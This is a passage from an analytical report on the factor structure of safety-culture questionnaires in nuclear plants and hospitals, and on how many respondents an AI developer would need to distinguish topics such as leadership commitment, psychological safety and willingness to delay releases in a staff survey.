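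Some of the counts may not conflict, because they describe different levels of detail. After finding nine factors, Koves analyzed the larger ones further. Management commitment, which he then called management responsibility, split into five parts: respect, continuous improvement, performance indicators, resources and rewards. Barnes saw one general factor above all nine in the same survey. A single set of answers could therefore yield one factor, nine, or well over a dozen. The British survey is layered in the same way, with 15 parts inside six dimensions.

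The number of factors is a poor way to compare surveys. Factor correlations, which show how strongly particular topics correlate among individuals once random error is removed, matter more to an AI developer. Researchers studying nuclear power have tended to publish the number of factors, their names and a fit index, but not the factor correlations or the results for a competing one-factor model.

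An AI developer that borrowed one of these questionnaires would still need to test it. Shaw (2023), in *Development of a safety culture model and measure*, says that Britain's nuclear regulator is open to other industries using its survey for non-commercial purposes, but warns that an adapted version may measure inaccurately unless an academic partner tests it first. Even within the nuclear industry, reusing a survey can give less clear results. The French company AREVA gave the American survey, with one item removed and minor changes of wording, to staff in its nuclear fuel business, and about 673 people gave usable answers. Leadership was again the most important factor, but Koves found the factors "a little muddier" and had to take more liberty in interpreting them.

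He was not sure why, but one possibility he raised was that the respondents all worked for one organisation, whereas the original survey covered 63 plants. If plants differ in how good their managers, training and communication are, those differences help to separate the topics into distinct factors in the combined data. Within one company everybody has the same top management, so some of those differences disappear. An AI developer that surveyed only its own staff would be in the same position as AREVA, probably with fewer respondents.

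## Results from hospitals

Hospitals are in some ways a closer comparison for AI developers than nuclear plants are. Many hospital staff are highly trained professionals who rely on their own judgement, and a senior person can overrule a junior colleague who has spotted a problem. Researchers have also factor-analysed the same two questionnaires many times, so differences in the questions explain less of the disagreement between studies. *Healthcare Professional's Perception of Patient Safety Measured by the Hospital Survey* (Okuyama, Galvao and Silva, 2018) combined 59 studies of one of these questionnaires, covering 755,415 practitioners.

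### The two questionnaires

The more widely used questionnaire is the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture. The original 2004 version has 42 items in 12 dimensions, and version 2.0, from 2019, has 32 items in 10. The other is the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire, which its developers adapted from a survey of airline staff. Its short form has 30 items in six dimensions.

| Subject | Hospital survey, original version | Safety Attitudes Questionnaire |
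|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Hospital management support; supervisor's expectations and actions | Perceptions of management |
| Errors and speaking up | Communication openness; nonpunitive response to error; feedback about error; frequency of reporting; organisational learning | Safety climate |
| Working together | Teamwork within units; teamwork across units; handoffs | Teamwork climate |
| Workload and conditions | Staffing | Working conditions; stress recognition |
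| General opinion | Overall perceptions of safety | Job satisfaction |

The dimensions of the hospital survey closest to psychological safety are communication openness and nonpunitive response to error. Neither questionnaire has a dimension for deference to expertise or willingness to delay.

### Where dimensions merge

In *Psychometric properties of the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture*, Hammer, Ernstmann and colleagues (2011) adapted the survey for medical directors, who belong to a hospital's top management, and analysed 547 replies from Germany. The 12-factor model had a CFI of 0.92 and an RMSEA of 0.05, both of which most researchers would accept. Yet nine of the 12 factors failed the Fornell–Larcker test of distinctness. A factor passes this test if the mean of its items' squared loadings, called the average variance extracted, is larger than its squared correlation with every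 other factor.

The test is strict. If every item loads 0.7, the average variance extracted is 0.49, and a factor fails if it correlates above 0.7 with another. All four factors in the 16-item example would fail when they correlate at 0.8, although they are separate by construction. Weak items make failure more likely. The directors' openness items had an average variance extracted of only 0.38, so openness would fail at any correlation above 0.62.

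Calculated from the published figures, each dimension's highest factor correlation with another dimension ranges from about 0.62 for frequency of reporting to 0.88 for feedback about error, which correlates most strongly with communication openness. The directors' views of these topics overlapped heavily, but the survey was further from measuring a single construct than "nine of 12 failed" suggests.

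Feedback about error also overlaps with organisational learning. In *Patient safety in surgical environments*, Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2010) surveyed 358 operating-theatre staff at a Norwegian university hospital, almost half of them physicians. The three learning items had an alpha of only 0.64. Combining them with the three feedback items raised it to 0.78, which the researchers took as support for 11 factors. But alpha usually rises when a scale gets longer. The alphas imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the two factors, which is high but not high enough to show that they are one factor.

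The strongest overlap between dimensions comes from a study outside hospitals. Martins, Bucher Andary and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Psychometric Evaluation of a Patient Safety Culture Instrument*, adapted the nursing-home version of the survey and analysed answers from 672 workers at two Swiss home-care agencies. They estimated overlap with the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, which compares item correlations across dimensions with those within dimensions and can be read roughly as a factor correlation. The ratio was 0.92 between organisational learning and management support, 0.91 between organisational learning and overall perceptions of safety, and 0.87 between management support and overall perceptions of safety. All three exceed the usual limit of 0.85.

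Researchers studying Norwegian nursing homes had merged these same three dimensions. Martins and colleagues tried merging them too, but kept them separate because the fit did not improve significantly. That is a weak reason, because merging dimensions normally makes a model fit somewhat worse, and they do not report how much worse the fit was.

Their main model also gives some support to a general factor. It has 1,261 degrees of freedom, as expected for a model with a single overall factor above the 13 dimensions, whereas a model that let the dimensions correlate freely would have 1,196. The model had a CFI of 0.94 and an RMSEA of 0.055, so one overall opinion accounts tolerably well for the correlations among the dimensions.

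In the operating theatres, learning merged with feedback about error, while in home care it merged with management support. The wording of the items may partly explain this difference. In the hospital survey, the learning and feedback items both mostly concern the respondent's own unit. In the Swiss survey, the learning items concern "this organisation", which staff may find hard to separate from its management. But most other Swiss items mention the organisation too, so wording cannot be the whole explanation.

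### Where dimensions stay apart

A Croatian study, *The safety attitudes questionnaire for out-of-hours service in primary healthcare* (Mesarić, Šimić and colleagues, 2020), found a weaker general factor. The researchers gave a 62-item version of the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire to staff who provide primary care at weekends and on holidays, and received 185 replies. They dropped 25 items and found five factors in the remaining 37. The general factor explained 42% of the common variance, compared with 80% in the 16-item example with factor correlations of 0.8.

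Ten of the 37 items lower that figure. They ask about stress and workload, such as whether fatigue makes the respondent less effective, and the general factor explains less than a quarter of each item's common variance. For the other 27 items, the published loadings give about 51%, close to the 50% in the version of the example with factor correlations of 0.5. A new analysis of those 27 items alone could give a different result, and 185 people is a small sample for 37 items.

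*Validation study of the safety attitudes questionnaire (SAQ) in public hospitals* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2017) also found that stress recognition was only weakly correlated with the other dimensions, in a survey of 1,689 staff at 27 hospitals in northern China. Its correlations with the other five were 0.09 to 0.19, while those five correlated with each other at 0.39 to 0.58. A nurse can know that tired people make mistakes whether or not the hospital is well run. Job satisfaction also includes statements about the respondent, such as "I like my job", yet it correlated at 0.47 to 0.58 with the four dimensions other than stress recognition, so asking people about themselves is not enough to produce a separate factor. Whether the answer depends on how the employer behaves probably matters more.

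Mesarić and colleagues conclude that stress recognition is not part of safety culture. They may be right, but low correlations alone are a poor reason to drop a topic. Dropping weakly correlated topics makes the analysis more likely to find a general factor, as may have happened in the American nuclear survey.

In the Croatian results, items from four of the questionnaire's original dimensions (management, working conditions, job satisfaction and safety climate) also merged into one large factor, which the researchers called organisation climate. The items closest to deference to expertise were part of the teamwork factor. One was about using input from relevant staff in decisions, and another was about settling disagreements by what is best for the patient. This fits the Safety Organizing Scale, in which deference items grouped with other habits of a careful team.

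The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire is less informative about psychological safety. In the Chinese study, the items on difficulty in speaking up and in discussing errors had loadings of just 0.09 and 0.12. Both items were negatively worded, and the researchers suspected that some people had misread the one about speaking up.

### Stopping work in the Norwegian ambulance service

The nearest hospital research comes to willingness to delay is a scale on stopping dangerous work. Norwegian researchers added it to the hospital survey because the number of events that staff had reported, one of the survey's outcome measures, correlated poorly with the safety dimensions. They took its four items from a safety survey for the offshore oil industry. Respondents rate whether they:

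- ask colleagues to stop when a job looks risky
- report dangerous situations
- stop working if it could be dangerous to continue
- have colleagues who would stop them if they worked dangerously

Sørskår, Abrahamsen and colleagues sent this extended survey to ambulance and air-ambulance staff across Norway in late 2016 (*Psychometric properties of the Norwegian version of the hospital survey*, 2018). About 27% took part, and 1,154 people answered all 46 items. The planned model with 13 factors had a CFI of 0.92 and an RMSEA of 0.043. The stop-work items loaded between 0.57 and 0.79 on their factor, and their scale had an alpha of 0.77.

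Scores on stopping work correlated at 0.29 to 0.46 with the other 12 dimensions, while communication openness and feedback about error correlated at 0.68 with each other. Dividing the correlation between two subscores by the square root of the product of their alphas corrects for random error and gives a rough estimate of the correlation between the factors.

| Dimension | Correlation with stopping work | After correction |
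|---|---|---|
| Overall perceptions of safety | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Organisational learning | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Communication openness | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Own manager | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Nonpunitive response to error | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Hospital management support | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Handoffs | 0.29 | 0.37 |

The same correction raises the correlation between openness and feedback to 0.88. Random error therefore does not explain why stopping work is less closely related to the other factors. Ambulance staff who thought well of hospital management were only somewhat more likely to say that they and their colleagues stop dangerous work.

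An exploratory analysis supports the same conclusion. Kaiser's rule gave eight factors instead of 13. Openness, feedback, learning and most of the items on the respondent's own manager loaded on one factor. Staffing shared a factor with overall perceptions of safety, and handoffs shared one with teamwork across units. By elimination, stopping work and hospital management support probably each had its own factor.

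For an AI developer, this suggests that what people would do about a danger can be fairly distinct from what they think of their leaders. It does not show that willingness to delay would be a separate factor, because the scale differs from the other dimensions in more than topic. Three of its four items are about the respondent, while most of the survey is about the unit, the manager or the hospital. It also had the highest average of the 13 dimensions, 4.06 out of 5, perhaps because people rate their own conduct generously, as nuclear workers seemed to do when rating their personal responsibility for safety.

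The scale has no item on whether managers would stop work, and such an item might have grouped with those on management support. It also omits the consequences of stopping, such as losing a contract or giving a competitor a head start. Sørskår and colleagues add that rescue workers are expected to carry on in dangerous conditions to save a patient, so a low score may reflect the job rather than a poor safety culture.

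One item elsewhere in the survey comes closer to the conflict between speed and safety. It is about whether the respondent's manager wants people to work faster when pressure builds up, even if it means taking shortcuts. It loaded 0.57 on the manager factor, while the other three items loaded between 0.73 and 0.87. Negative wording is probably not the only cause of the lower loading, since another negatively worded item on that factor loaded 0.73. Some staff apparently thought their manager was supportive in general but less so under pressure. One item cannot establish a factor, and shortcuts are a normal part of emergency work, but an AI developer would have good reason to write several items on what managers do when a deadline is close.

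### Recent results on version 2.0

Some factors still overlap in the revised hospital survey. *Portuguese cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the hospital survey* (Freitas, Silva and Eiras, 2025) analysed 2,604 responses from seven Portuguese hospitals. The 10-factor model fitted acceptably, with a CFI of 0.93 and an RMSEA of 0.05, but organisational learning and response to error correlated at 0.88.

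The researchers conclude that only three of the 10 dimensions are clearly distinct. However, they compared the average variance extracted with the correlations between dimensions instead of the squared correlations, which makes the test much harder to pass. With squared correlations and their published values for the average variance extracted, only learning and response to error fail. Those published values are higher than the loadings in their confirmatory model imply. When the values are recalculated from the loadings, communication openness also fails and the other seven dimensions pass.

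The overlap between learning and response to error may come partly from the revision. In the original survey, the items on response to error were all about blame. Version 2.0 added an item on whether the unit "focuses on learning rather than blaming individuals", which mentions both topics. The corrected correlation between the two dimensions was about 0.64 among both the German directors and the Norwegian ambulance staff, who answered the older items.

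Correlations differed in other studies of version 2.0. In *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of the Chinese version*, learning correlated at 0.83 with communication about error, the new name for feedback about error. In *Cross-cultural adaptation and validation of hospital survey on patient safety culture*, which surveyed nurses in Bangladesh, the subscores correlated at no more than 0.43, with the highest correlation again between openness and communication about error. Such low correlations could mean that the nurses distinguished the topics sharply, or that their answers contained a lot of random error.

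Bagnasco, Catania and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Hospital Survey on Patient Safety Culture 2.0*, report the best fit, with a CFI of 0.99 and an RMSEA of 0.02 for 473 staff at two Italian hospitals. They used a different estimation method from the Portuguese researchers, which alone can change the indices. They also give no factor correlations, so their result shows that 10 factors are compatible with the answers, but not that all 10 are necessary.

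### How good the evidence is

Alsalem, Bowie and Morrison (2018), in *Assessing safety climate in acute hospital settings*, reviewed five questionnaires published between 2004 and 2014, including the original hospital survey, the Safety Attitudes Questionnaire and the Safety Organizing Scale. They rated three of the development studies as good and two as fair. They found that reporting had improved since earlier reviews, but still judged the evidence for the questionnaires to be limited. Only the Safety Organizing Scale's developers had compared scores with independent outcomes, namely medication errors and patient falls. The hospital survey had no explicit theory behind its dimensions, and several of its adaptations had performed less well than the original.

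The review also sorted all 141 items by topic. Of these, 29 were about top management's support for safety and three were about work pressure. Analyses of hospital questionnaires have therefore had little chance of finding a factor for the conflict between safety and speed, even if staff perceive that conflict.

In the largest study, *Multilevel psychometric properties of the AHRQ hospital survey on patient safety culture*, Sorra and Dyer (2010) analysed 50,513 responses from 331 US hospitals and found support for all 12 dimensions, with a few exceptions. According to Alsalem and colleagues, Sorra and Dyer examined model fit only for the six dimensions that have four items. Testing each dimension separately can show that its items belong together, but not that it differs from the other dimensions. The German, ambulance, Portuguese and Italian studies fitted all the dimensions at once, but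 none reports how well a single factor fitted the same answers.

Dimensions with similar names may also measure different things. In *Patient Safety Culture and Safety Attitudes in the Estonian Context*, staff completed two questionnaires, and similar dimensions correlated at 0.30 to 0.42 between them, which was lower than the researchers had expected. A developer should therefore be wary of assuming that "teamwork" or "management" measures the same thing in two surveys.

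### Which distinctions recur

Three of the studies let us compare factor correlations for the same pairs of topics. The German and Norwegian figures are subscore correlations corrected for random error. The Portuguese figures appear to be factor correlations already, because subscores with those reliabilities could hardly correlate as highly as 0.88.

| Pair of dimensions | German medical directors | Norwegian ambulance staff | Portuguese hospital staff |
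|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management and openness | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.34 |
| Hospital management and supervisors | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| Supervisors and openness | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Openness and response to error | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Openness and communication about error | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Learning and communication about error | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The most consistent distinction is between hospital management and openness. Respondents' views of top management do not determine whether they think staff can speak up, which supports treating leadership commitment and psychological safety as separate topics at an AI developer. This support is weaker if leadership means the respondent's own supervisor, because ratings of supervisors are much more closely related to ratings of openness in all three studies.

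Ratings of management and supervisors are also distinct, though less so among the German directors. Directors are part of top management and may see supervisors as carrying out the directors' policies. An AI company that surveyed only its executives could therefore miss a gap between the two that its engineers see clearly.

Openness, communication about error and learning are much less reliably distinct from one another. In some studies they are nearly indistinguishable, and which dimensions merge seems to depend on the survey's wording and the setting. An AI developer could probably cover all three with fewer items and one score.

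Hospital studies provide little evidence on deference to expertise. The closest item in the hospital survey is an openness item on whether staff feel free to question the decisions of people with more authority. Its loading was the highest of the openness items for ambulance staff (0.78) but the lowest for the German directors (0.51). The item also doesn't measure whether the more knowledgeable person makes the decision. The stop-work scale gives one promising result on willingness to delay.

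## What a few hundred respondents can show

The factor correlations for German, Norwegian and Portuguese health workers come from samples of 547 to 2,604 people. An AI developer that surveys its own staff might get a few hundred responses, with perhaps 60 from a single department. How much the developer can learn from these responses depends on how good the survey items are, how many items cover each topic, and how similar the topics are.

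### Why "ten respondents per item" fails

Researchers often base their sample size on the number of survey items. *Development and Validation of the Large Language Model Privacy Concern Assessment Questionnaire* started from a rule of ten respondents per item. *Development and Psychometric Validation of the Mistreatment Questionnaire for Medical Trainees (MQMT)* used the same rule to set a minimum of 280 people for 28 items. Other rules set a fixed minimum. IEA (2026), an organisation that compares school systems internationally, describes a minimum of 200 for each group of respondents, but notes that the guidelines in the literature are inconsistent.

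If the 16-item survey is extended to 32 items and the new items are as good as the old ones, each topic's score becomes more reliable, so the longer survey needs fewer respondents for the same precision. The ten-per-item rule would instead raise the requirement from 160 respondents to 320.

MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues tested such rules on artificial data in *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (1999). They set up nine populations with known factors by combining three designs (10 items and three factors, 20 items and three factors, and 20 items and seven factors) with high, mixed or low communalities. An item's communality is the share of its variance that the factors explain. If the item reflects only one factor, this is its squared loading, or 0.49 in the 16-item example. The researchers drew 100 samples of each of four sizes from every population and compared the loadings from the resulting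 3,600 factor analyses with the true ones.

Some samples gave no usable solution, either because the software failed to converge on one or because it estimated a negative error variance, and a variance can't be negative. The table shows the percentage of samples that gave a usable solution for surveys of 20 items.

| Factors | Communalities | 60 people | 100 people | 200 people | 400 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
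| 3 | Low (0.2 to 0.4) | 87% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 7 | High (0.6 to 0.8) | 40% | 75% | 92% | 97% |
| 7 | Low (0.2 to 0.4) | 4% | 16% | 46% | 81% |

With 20 items, a sample of 200 has ten people per item. That was plenty for three factors, even with poor items (those with low communalities), but with seven factors and poor items, fewer than half of the samples gave a usable solution. The match between estimated and true loadings followed the same pattern. Samples of 200 or 400 were adequate in every condition except seven factors with poor items.

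MacCallum and colleagues suggest rough numbers for different situations:

| Communalities | Factors | Respondents needed |
|---|---|---|
| All above about 0.6 | Well measured | Possibly under 100 |
| Around 0.5 | Few, with several items each | 100 to 200 |
| Mostly below 0.5 | Few, with six or seven items each | Well over 100 |
| Mostly below 0.5 | Few, with three or four items each | At least 300 |
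| Mostly below 0.5 | Many, weakly measured | Well over 500 |

The 16-item survey belongs in the second row. If its loadings were 0.5 instead of 0.7, its communalities would be 0.25 and it would need at least 300 respondents.

Simulations that Wolf and colleagues published in 2013 also support using more items per factor. *Measurement equivalence of child feeding and eating measures* reports that, in these simulations, a single factor with loadings of 0.5 required 190 respondents when it had three or four items, but only 90 when it had six or eight. The rule of ten respondents per item would give 30 to 40 people in the first case and 60 to 80 in the second. Both figures are too low, and they rise as items are added, whereas the required sample in the simulations fell.

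None of these figures shows how many respondents are needed to tell two similar topics apart. MacCallum and colleagues used populations whose true factors were uncorrelated, and they extracted the correct number of factors in every analysis. An AI developer would not know the correct number and would expect the factors in its survey to be strongly correlated.

### How precisely a survey can estimate a factor correlation

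Take two four-item scores from the 16-item survey, such as leadership commitment and willingness to delay, and suppose that their factors correlate at 0.8. With a reliability of 0.794 each, the scores themselves then correlate at 0.635. In a sample of N people, a correlation r has a standard error of about (1 − r²) / √N. Dividing this by the reliability ρ gives an approximate 95% interval for the factor correlation φ:

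φ ± 1.96 × (1 − r²) / (ρ√N)

With 250 respondents, the standard error is 0.597 / (0.794 × 15.8) = 0.048, and the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.89. The table gives the intervals a typical survey would produce for other values.

| True factor correlation | 60 respondents | 250 respondents | 1,000 respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.43 to 0.57 |
| 0.8 | 0.61 to 0.99 | 0.71 to 0.89 | 0.75 to 0.85 |
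| 0.9 | 0.74 to 1.06 | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.86 to 0.94 |
| 0.95 | 0.81 to 1.09 | 0.88 to 1.02 | 0.92 to 0.98 |

No correlation can exceed 1, so the upper limits above 1 simply mean that the survey could not rule out identical factors.

The formula treats the reliability as known. If a developer took the reliability from somebody else's survey, the intervals would be too narrow, because that figure has sampling error too. Estimating it from the same answers is less of a problem, since the errors in the two estimates partly cancel. A full factor model would give a slightly narrower interval for 250 respondents, from 0.72 to 0.88. Both calculations assume that the model is correct, that answers are roughly normally distributed and that people answer independently of their colleagues. Real surveys usually violate all three to some degree, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

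With 250 respondents, a developer could easily reject a single factor if two topics correlated at 0.5 or 0.8. At 0.9 the result would be borderline, and at 0.95 the developer would more likely than not fail to distinguish the two topics. To have an 80% chance of showing that a factor correlation is below 1, the developer would need about 110 respondents if the true value is 0.8, 300 if it is 0.9 and 930 if it is 0.95. Using a full factor model would reduce these numbers by roughly a quarter.

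The chi-square test of all six factor correlations at once has a better chance of detecting an overlap of 0.95, because it combines the evidence from six pairs of topics. But a significant result does not show which pair is distinct. A developer deciding whether to report delay separately from leadership would still need a precise estimate for that pair.

The number of respondents also affects the result under Rönkkö and Cho's guideline, which uses the upper limit of the correlation's confidence interval. With the same true correlation of 0.8, a survey of 250 people would typically show a "marginal" problem and a survey of 60 a "moderate" one. Even with a true correlation of 0.7, a survey would need about 290 respondents to bring the upper limit below 0.8, the guideline's threshold for no evidence of a problem.

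Sixty people are therefore too few to establish a department's factor structure. With an interval from 0.61 to 0.99, the two opinions could be clearly different or almost the same. Comparing departments is harder still. If the true correlation were 0.8 in one department of 60 and 0.5 in another, the estimated difference would have a standard error of 0.17, and a test would miss the difference more often than not.

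Boomsma and Hoogland (2001) say that researchers with fewer than about 200 respondents are likely to run into impossible estimates and models that do not converge, which means the software may not produce a result. They say neither problem has a really satisfying solution.

Small surveys are not necessarily biased, though. In *The effects of sampling error and model characteristics*, Anderson simulated confirmatory factor analyses with 50 to 300 respondents. Except for relations between factors with only two items each, the estimates were generally right on average, but they could vary a lot between samples. The Safety Organizing Scale has only two items on deference to expertise, so anyone who borrowed them would have another reason to add more items on that topic.

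### A survey with 160 complete answers

For *The safety attitudes questionnaire*, Bondevik, Hofoss and colleagues (2014) gave a Norwegian version of the questionnaire to nurses and doctors at 17 general practices and seven out-of-hours clinics. Of the 510 people invited, 266 responded, and 160 of those answered every item. The average item was missing only 2.4% of its answers, but different people skipped different items, so the researchers lost 40% of their respondents by requiring complete answers.

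Bondevik and colleagues tested five dimensions: teamwork climate, safety climate, job satisfaction, working conditions and perceptions of management. Each fitted well by itself, with a CFI between 0.98 and 1.00. When they put all 31 items into one five-factor model, the CFI fell to 0.86, well below even the older standard of 0.90, and the RMSEA was 0.07. They acknowledge that the combined result is less clear-cut, but still judge the fit acceptable and describe the five factors as confirmed.

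As in Sorra and Dyer's hospital study, the separate tests could not show that the dimensions differ from one another. Of the 465 correlations among the 31 items, 378 are between items on different dimensions, and only the combined model uses those.

The small sample explains part of the poor fit. Chi-square tends to be too high when a model has many items and few respondents, which lowers the CFI. But a rough correction for this raises the CFI only to about 0.88. Skewed answers and items that reflect two dimensions may account for some of the rest, but these explanations would be hard to tell apart with 160 people. The researchers also do not report how well a single-factor model fitted, so their results do not show whether five factors describe these answers much better than one.

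### Skewed ratings and "don't know" answers

Most of the Norwegian answers were favourable, with an average of 4.7 out of 5 for "I like my job". If staff at an AI developer answered like this, the survey would contain less information than the number of respondents suggests. For example, if 4% of 250 respondents disagreed that their manager listens to bad news, the estimate of whether critics of their manager also expect the company to rush releases would depend heavily on ten people.

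Polychoric correlations suit skewed answers better, but the software must estimate the thresholds at which an underlying opinion changes from one answer to the next. A five-point scale has four thresholds, so 16 items have 64. The final version of the questionnaire on mistreatment of medical trainees also had 16 five-point items. Its developers cite simulations in which a common method for such data needed at least 250 respondents when each factor had two to four items, and 500 when each had five or six. By that standard, 250 respondents would be just enough for the 16-item survey.

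"Don't know" answers reduce the sample further. If 5% of staff chose "don't know" on each of the 16 items, independently across items, only 44% would have a complete set of answers, or 110 people out of 250. Analysts can avoid this loss by using methods that include incomplete responses. But these methods assume that each missing answer is an opinion the survey failed to record, and a recruiter who has never seen a release decision may have no opinion on whether leaders would postpone one.

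If the developer leaves these staff out, the results describe only people close to release decisions. If it removes the "don't know" option, they will probably guess from their general impression, and the topics will look too similar. If it drops items that many people could not answer, as the American nuclear researchers did, items on willingness to delay could be the first removed. It would be better to report how many people chose "don't know" and to run the analysis both with and without them.

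### Who declines to respond

At a developer with 500 staff, 250 answers would be a response rate of 50%, close to the 52% in Norway, while at one with 5,000 staff it would be 5%. The formula gives the same interval for both. The interval would narrow to between 0.73 and 0.87 if the smaller company only wanted to describe its current staff and the respondents were a random half of them, which is rarely the case.

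In a Norwegian survey, 72% of nurses and 39% of doctors responded. Bondevik and colleagues suggest that nurses may have been able to fill in the survey during working hours, whereas most doctors had to do it in unpaid time. The rate was lowest, at 33%, among doctors in out-of-hours clinics, who often worked there for only a small part of their week. At an AI developer, the engineers preparing a launch may have the least time for a survey, and they probably know the most about how the company behaves near a deadline.

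Non-response can change factor correlations as well as averages. If two topics correlate at 0.8 among all staff, and the third of staff with the lowest overall opinion of the company's approach to safety do not answer, the correlation among the rest would be about 0.62. It falls because respondents differ less in their overall opinion, which is the main reason the two topics correlate. The developer would conclude that staff views on the two topics are more distinct than they are.

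If the middle third did not respond instead, leaving only enthusiasts and critics, the correlation would rise to about 0.86. Real non-response is rarely this clear-cut, and its effect would usually be smaller. Still, a correlation of 0.62 is well outside the interval of 0.71 to 0.89 for 250 respondents, and a larger sample with the same pattern of non-response would narrow the interval without reducing the bias.

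A developer can partly check whether critics are staying silent by comparing response rates across departments, job types and levels of seniority. The comparison cannot reveal this if critics stay silent at similar rates in every department. It also requires some information about who answered, which could discourage the people the developer most needs to hear from.

### Getting more from a small survey

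The easiest improvement is to write better items. The table shows how the interval would change with different items, given 250 respondents and a true factor correlation of 0.8.

| Items per topic | Loading of each item | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.73 to 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.73 to 0.87 |

Raising the loadings from 0.7 to 0.8 helps about as much as doubling the number of items or increasing the number of respondents from 250 to 430. Cole, Abitante and colleagues recommend calculating a study's power with both the highest and the lowest plausible values of anything unknown in advance. For a new survey at an AI developer, those unknowns would include the loadings. If the lowest plausible loading is 0.5, the developer should expect an interval that almost reaches 1, and it would do better to test the items on a small group before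 sending them to everyone.

MacCallum and colleagues advise aiming for an average communality of at least 0.7, which means loadings of about 0.84. The final items on mistreatment of medical trainees all had loadings of at least 0.81, but most items in the safety surveys described so far did not. A survey designer can easily get high loadings by asking nearly the same question four times, but the score would then cover only a small part of the topic.

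Deleting weak items carries a similar risk. In the Norwegian study, the item that correlated least with the rest of the management dimension stated that managers do not knowingly compromise patient safety. Its correlation was 0.25, compared with 0.59 for the two highest items. A developer that kept only the most strongly correlated items might lose the question it cares about most. Rewriting such an item is usually better than removing it.

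A second option is to give each person only part of the survey. Suppose the developer wants 32 items but thinks staff will answer only 24. It could give everyone eight common items, two on each topic, and divide the other 24 into three blocks of eight. Each person then answers the common items and two blocks chosen at random. Because the missing answers are determined at random, the analyst can combine the data without the bias that skipped questions can cause.

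With 250 respondents, however, this design would get only about 167 answers to each item in a rotating block, and only about 83 people would answer both items in any pair from two different rotating blocks. It is useful mainly if more people respond because the form is shorter. If people instead choose how much to answer, as in the extended part of the AI Whistleblower Initiative's survey, those who continue may have stronger views than those who stop.

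Bayesian methods add information from outside the survey. The analyst specifies in advance a distribution of plausible values for the factor correlation, called a prior, and combines it with the survey answers. In the three health-care studies, the correlation between hospital management and openness ranged from 0.34 to 0.63. A developer could use that range to set a prior for the correlation between leadership commitment and psychological safety, centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.15.

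If a department of 60 then produced an estimate of 0.8, the combined estimate would be about 0.71, with an interval from 0.55 to 0.87. For a company with 250 respondents and the same estimate of 0.8, the combined estimate would be 0.77, with an interval from 0.68 to 0.86, so the prior matters much more for the department. But the department's extra precision comes entirely from assuming that its staff resemble hospital staff, which nobody has tested. A sceptic with a prior centred on 0.9 would reach a different answer from the same 60 people. Using priors to rule out impossible results, such as negative error variances, is easier to defend.

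The most promising option is for companies to pool their results without sharing anyone's answers. Factor analysis normally needs only the variances and covariances of the items, which for 16 items come to 136 numbers. Each company could calculate its own matrix and send it to a university or another third party, together with the number of respondents. If company k has nₖ respondents and covariance matrix Sₖ, the pooled matrix is

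S = Σ(nₖ − 1)Sₖ / Σ(nₖ − 1)

Differences between companies' average scores do not affect S because each company's covariances are measured around its own averages. Four companies with 250 respondents each would provide 1,000 in total, narrowing the interval for a correlation of 0.8 to between 0.75 and 0.85. By pooling their data, the companies could also distinguish a correlation of 0.95 from 1, which none of them could reliably do alone.

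The companies would have to use identical items, and the pooled estimate would make sense only if those items worked in much the same way at each company. Polychoric correlations would require more detailed data, such as a table for each pair of items showing how many people gave each combination of answers. Rare combinations could identify someone. Even with covariances, an outsider could work out one person's answers if a company released the averages and covariances for a group of 60 and then for the same group without that person. Companies should therefore release results only for large groups that do not overlap.

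A developer could publish its matrix even if no other company took part. Anyone could then use it to fit a one-factor model or estimate the factor correlations, which readers of most of the nuclear and hospital studies cannot do.

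## Staff grouped in teams, jobs and companies

People usually think of culture as something a group shares, but most factor analyses of safety surveys describe how individuals differ from one another. Pooling companies' covariance matrices goes further by removing all differences between companies before the analysis. The analysis can then show whether, within a company, employees who rate their leaders higher also have more faith that the company would delay a release, but not whether staff at companies with better-rated leaders are more likely to expect a delay.

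Two survey topics can be related differently among people within a company than among company averages. For example, people with a good manager might rate both psychological safety and deference to expertise highly, so that the two correlate at 0.6 within each company. But if the company where people argue most freely is also the one where the founder overrules everybody, the companies' averages on the two topics might be unrelated, or even negatively related.

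### The two-level factor model

A two-level model splits each answer into the average for the respondent's group and the respondent's deviation from that average. The covariances split in the same way, and each part gets its own factor model:

Σ_total = Σ_B + Σ_W

Σ_B = Λ_B Φ_B Λ_Bᵀ + Θ_B

Σ_W = Λ_W Φ_W Λ_Wᵀ + Θ_W

B stands for "between groups" and W for "within groups". The other symbols mean the same as in the ordinary factor equation. The two levels can differ in their loadings, factor correlations and number of factors. Guenole (2016), in *The Importance of Isomorphism for Conclusions about Homology*, notes that researchers commonly need fewer factors at the group level and that loadings there tend to be higher. One plausible reason is that a company's leaders influence hiring, budgets and promotions together, so the company's average scores on different topics move together.

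Meuleman and Billiet (2009) explain in *A Monte Carlo sample size study* that the covariances of groups' averages also contain some of the variation among individuals. An analyst therefore can't estimate the between-group part by simply running a factor analysis on the averages. With n respondents per group, the averages have covariances of Σ_B + Σ_W / n. The within-group term, Σ_W / n, is small when n is large, but it can still matter when groups are much alike, because the between-group term, Σ_B, is then small too.

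### How much groups differ

The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in answers that lies between groups. Morrow and colleagues tested it in their survey of 63 American nuclear plants and found it statistically significant for the total score and all nine factors. They did not publish its size, but they did publish F statistics, from which it can be derived. F compares the variation between plants' averages with the variation among colleagues at the same plant, and is about 1 if plants do not differ. With n respondents per plant, the intraclass correlation is

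(F − 1) / (F − 1 + n)

The average plant had 46 respondents, so an F of 3.71 for the total score implies that about 6% of the variation lay between plants. The other 94%, which includes random error, was among people at the same plant. The same calculation, which assumes that the plants are equal in size, gives all the figures in the table except F.

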